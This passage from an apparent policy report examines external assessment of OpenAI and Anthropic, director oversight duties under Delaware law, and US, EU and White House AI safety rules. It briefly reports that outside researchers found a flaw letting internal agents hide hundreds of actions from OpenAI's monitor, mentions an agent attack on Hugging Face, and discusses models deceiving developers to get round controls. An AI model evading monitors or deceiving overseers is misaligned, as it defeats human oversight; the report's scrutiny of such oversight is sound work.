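Critics objected within hours that this was not the access Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read employees' Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to interview staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual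 members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's main points match the published terms.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also criticised the agreements. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni said he had watched auditors, in his last week at OpenAI, negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Both are in dispute with the company, though Balesni's account is first-hand.

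Such restrictions could have kept an assessor from learning of the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor limited to one training run and a list of approved contacts might never have met the on-call staff who knew about the agents' message board in June. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a purpose of outside assessment.

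OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request an official statement about anything they learn informally. The company also has secrets to protect, and thieves can target assessors. According to its *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, although it believed the attackers had not reached anything sensitive.

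The lack of standards is a good reason to start small, but it doesn't explain the gap between the agreements and Altman's pledge. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, yet gave METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI connected its agreements with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. As thezvi observed, OpenAI did not mention the pledge.

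The assessors' rights to publish have nevertheless improved. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the new terms, Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. This supports OpenAI's description of a first phase, and the planned second study by Transluce will be an early test of that description.

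None of the four assessors has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which an internal auditor would normally check first. This may be the most important omission, and giving the assessors better access wouldn't fix it.

### First findings

The November agreements do not appear to have produced published findings yet, but an earlier trial did. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not verified this.

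Two outside assessors needed only three weeks to show that OpenAI's monitor could be running without catching everything. OpenAI isn't unusual, since a METR employee also found several weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March. Both companies let outsiders look for these faults and announce that they had found some, which is evidence in favour of embedded assessment.

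In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that this work had begun before the embedded programme and was separate from it. If AI caused much of the increase, the finding bears on Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and therefore on its remaining promises to delay. McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors speed up too. His reason is plausible, but the redactions make METR's work harder to check and remove the evidence outsiders would need to tell how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

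### Who chooses, who pays and who hears the results

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors. A developer that wanted an easy review could pick a lenient assessor or not invite a strict one back. Anthropic has set conditions for independence, such as barring its assessors from holding shares in the company or taking funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

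METR takes no payment for its assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. It raised commitments of about $71 million from donors in the six months to August, so it could survive losing a developer's goodwill, but it can't do this kind of work without an invitation. OpenAI compensates some assessors with money or cheaper computing power and has said the payment never depends on the result, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing blog. An assessor that hopes for another contract could still feel pressure to please the developer.

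Goodfire is the least independent of the four. OpenAI's researchers are the main users of its work, and thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a board that wants a second opinion on management should treat Goodfire as support for the first line.

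An internal auditor reports to the board by definition, but in the published accounts of the November agreements, OpenAI doesn't promise that the outside assessors' findings will go directly to its Safety and Security Committee. After the summer trial, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary. It is not publicly known whether the committee received the full report or only management's account of it.

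The committee could ask to choose the assessors, receive each full report when management does, and meet the assessors without executives present. Directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so the usual argument for redaction, that trade secrets might reach competitors, does not apply to them.

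## What the law asks of directors and developers

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors must do to oversee them. Newer statutes and codes regulate the developers themselves. Both could push a board to ask about the assumptions behind a safety metric, but few existing rules require anyone to do so.

### Ice cream and aircraft

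Directors of a Delaware corporation must make a good-faith effort to oversee it. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* doctrine, after a 1996 case. Directors can be personally liable if they never set up a system to report on the company's central risks, or if they set one up and consciously ignored it or its warnings. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed.

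In 2015 three people died after listeria contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell, a Texas company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the directors go ahead. Company records supported his claims that the board had no food safety committee, no procedure requiring managers to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received worrying reports. The directors received favourable news, but the minutes gave no sign that they ever heard of those reports.

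A lower court had dismissed this claim because Blue Bell followed federal food rules, paid outsiders to test for contamination and gave directors regular reports on operations. The Supreme Court disagreed, since a company can follow the rules for its factories without anyone telling the board whether the food is safe.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the shareholder lawsuit that followed in a series of cases about disasters with unsafe products. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors did not discuss it regularly, that managers reported on it only when they saw fit, and that directors treated the first crash as a public-relations problem. In September 2021, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn let the shareholders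 sue the directors both for having no reporting system and for ignoring a warning. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

At that stage, judges assume that a plaintiff's specific claims are true and decide only whether they would justify letting the case proceed, so neither court found that the claims were true. The decisions still show which gaps in a board's oversight can expose its members to a lawsuit.

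### How far the duty reaches AI developers

*Director Oversight of AI Requires Strong Processes and Good-Faith Engagement*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises boards that the same expectations apply to AI. Blue Bell made almost nothing but ice cream, and Boeing depended on safe aircraft, so the courts regarded safety as central to both companies. A shareholder could argue that the safety of AI models is likewise central to OpenAI or Anthropic. That argument would be harder to make about Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

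The greater obstacle is that shareholders must prove bad faith. The judges in *Marchand v. Barnhill* said they were examining only whether directors had tried to put a reporting system in place, not whether it had worked. OpenAI has had a safety committee since 2024, and Anthropic's directors receive regular risk reports, so shareholders would find it very difficult to show that either board had made no effort.

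The directors in the invented case who saw "98 percent: pass" would almost certainly escape liability, because they had a committee and it received a report. Their risk would be greater if the slide had included the Portuguese result and they had knowingly ignored it. Under *Caremark*, directors can be liable for failing to set up a reporting system or for knowingly ignoring what is reported to them, but hardly ever for problems the reports miss. A cynical director might conclude that it was safer not to ask what a test assumed. Morrison Foerster instead recommends that directors have internal auditors or outsiders check that controls exist in practice, and that the minutes show the board asked questions.

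Courts are also more willing to blame directors for overlooking lawbreaking than for misjudging a business risk. In 2009 Citigroup's directors defeated an oversight suit even though the bank had lost billions on subprime mortgages. Many of the risks at an AI developer are lawful too. For example, no rule forbids releasing a model that refuses only 70 percent of dangerous requests in Portuguese. But several US states have made it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. A director who ignores a warning that staff are skipping promised tests may therefore be ignoring a breach of the law, which is much closer to the cases shareholders win.

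Hugging Face could not use this doctrine against OpenAI's directors, because they owe the duty to their company and its shareholders. The public also cannot sue the directors of a Delaware PBC for neglecting its stated purpose. Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 2 percent stake is worth about $17 billion, so a public offering would let much smaller investors sue. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, which leaves the attorneys general as the main check on its directors.

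As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have brought an oversight suit over an AI developer's safety tests. California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face relies on other laws and names the Foundation and the company as defendants, not individual directors. Delaware's rules also do not cover Microsoft, which is incorporated in Washington State, or SpaceX, which moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

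### Three states with one template

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as sharing a single template. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. The table compares these laws with the European and White House rules.

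| Rules | In force | Who must look behind the developer's own results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Nobody; the developer describes how it uses outside assessors | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Nobody; as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | An outside auditor, for compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
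| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Outside evaluators in many cases, and the EU's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | An outside auditor and a board committee | None |

All three states require developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). Illinois defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and tests for them, but the developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. If the company in the invented case had promised to send its model 1,000 harmful requests and require it to refuse 95 percent of them, it would have kept that promise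 with a test written only in English.

Two provisions in the laws might help an outsider notice a gap in a developer's safety tests. With each new model, a developer must publish the languages the model supports, and a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. A careful reader who saw Portuguese on the list of languages could ask whether the refusal test had included it.

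Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company advertised the 98 percent and left out the 70 percent, an attorney general could call that misleading. However, Illinois's law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Not knowing about the Portuguese result could therefore protect executives, because they could claim this exemption.

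### The Illinois audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI had endorsed it (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty for which Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent in California or New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification.

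Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and any other material the audit reasonably needs. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The audit report must cover departures from the law, the reasons for them and the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given the senior staff in charge enough authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

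None of the assessors at OpenAI is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules, so this audit would fill a gap. But the auditor examines compliance, and a developer can comply fully with a framework that relies on poor tests. A good auditor might treat the missing languages as a weakness in the company's controls, though the law doesn't require this. The law also doesn't require the developer to give its directors the full report, so they could receive the same redacted copy as the public.

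The audits start in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* argues that the delay gives auditors time to develop expertise. The most capable models of 2028 may also be very different from those legislators had in mind.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Illinois developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test was a test of that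 kind. California would answer its critics that its lawsuit didn't depend on this definition.

Illinois's whistleblower protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities, someone with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law would not clearly protect an employee dismissed for how he communicated with METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI gave him that reason for his dismissal.

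Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints and responses with directors at least quarterly. A director accused in a complaint does not receive it. California has required the same since January 2026. This is the most direct route from an employee to the board in any of the state laws, and it does not depend on an executive deciding what directors need to know. But the engineer in the invented case might doubt that a few dozen Portuguese prompts amounted to a "specific and substantial danger", and so never use the channel.

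Only a state's attorney general can enforce its law. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. OpenAI takes in that much every 13 minutes, based on its annualised revenue of about $40 billion. In the earlier example, where a month's delay cost $670 million in sales, the fine equals the cost of about an hour's delay. A shareholder suit could cost far more, as the Boeing settlement shows, and a proven breach of a state law would make such a suit easier to bring.

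### Two bills about auditors

SB 813 was one of two California bills from 2025 that dealt with who checks AI developers. As introduced, it would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. These bodies would have set the standard of evidence, so they could have asked whether a test was any good. The danger is that developers would prefer the most lenient certifier, and injured people would find it harder to sue.

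AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow independence rules, and would have given the public a way to complain about their conduct. It would not have set rules on which developers must be audited or what auditors should look for. Neither bill had led to mandatory audits in California by July 2026, when Latham & Watkins compared the state's law with Illinois's.

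### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers the quality of the tests in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act and can use the Code to show that they do. The safety chapter covers the most capable models. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

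Signatories must run evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A test has *internal validity* if its result reflects what it was supposed to measure and not, for example, a crashed network. It has *external validity* if the result would also hold outside the test. A developer that tested refusals only in English would have to explain why the result applied to Portuguese. Signatories then report their tests to the EU's AI Office, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If all five samples were in English, an official might well ask about other languages.

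The Code also assigns work to the *management body*, the European term for the people who direct a company, including those who supervise its executives. The supervisors, or a committee of theirs, should oversee how the company handles severe risks. Much as in the Three Lines Model, the head of internal audit, or someone else separate from the managers who own the risks, should assure the supervisors, who can overrule management, that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk are adequate, including the tests themselves.

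The Code comes closer than any other rule described here to requiring that somebody tell a board about weak assumptions, but it leaves developers considerable freedom in how they arrange this. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which has this role for EU purposes, may have little influence over decisions made in San Francisco. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the highest fine would be about $1.2 billion, which is enough to make it pay attention if officials are prepared to impose it.

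### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee would receive findings from both the team and the outsider and make sure managers fix the problems.

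The last promise is valuable because it sends outsiders' findings to directors. The published accounts of OpenAI's November agreements with its assessors include no such promise. An internal team that checks other people's controls resembles internal audit, but the Accord, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, doesn't make the team independent of management.

The auditor checks whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore approve the hypothetical monitor that missed a fifth of the agents' work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord's signatories have no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Supporters can reply that companies can adopt a one-page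 promise within months, while Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028.

Progress since the signing has mostly consisted of setting deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports those the White House announced after officials met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they shouldn't enter. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord. That review could be narrower than the original promise, because a committee can confirm that the company has hired an auditor without studying what the auditor found.

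The government may turn some of this into law. A federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was created on 4 October 2026 and was to make recommendations within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says the task force is considering compulsory incident reports, but he does not mention the quality of developers' tests.

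### Strict promises and enforceable ones

The state laws punish a large developer for breaking its framework but let it decide how strict the framework is. Critics can point out that this penalises ambition, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken the law, even though it ran more tests than a competitor that promised five and ran them all.

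Several developers loosened their promises after California's law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February. OpenAI named its Frontier Governance Framework, the less demanding of its two frameworks, as the one California can enforce. In June xAI removed its numerical limits. The timing fits the criticism that the law encourages weaker promises, but Anthropic gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason, and OpenAI kept its stricter framework alongside the new one. xAI had also renewed its limit on dishonesty in December 2025, when the law had passed and was about to take effect. The fine is worth only an hour's delay to a developer, which seems too small to have driven these changes by itself, although developers may also fear that a broken promise would be used against them in other lawsuits.

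The argument for modest but enforceable promises is that a company can abandon a voluntary promise just when it becomes hard to keep. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without having revised its Preparedness Framework, outsiders had a strict document to cite, but probably nothing that California could enforce under SB 53.

Enforceable promises are better if the law also stops developers from weakening them until they require nothing. Illinois makes developers publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, which reveals when they weaken a promise but doesn't prevent it. The European Code sets a minimum standard for the evidence, so a signatory can't meet it merely by promising less. American legislators could also set a minimum standard without choosing thresholds or tests for the whole industry. They could require each developer to write down the assumptions behind its main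 safety metrics, as Microsoft already requires of its staff, and to give that document to the board. Developers could comply at little expense, and an auditor could easily check that they had.
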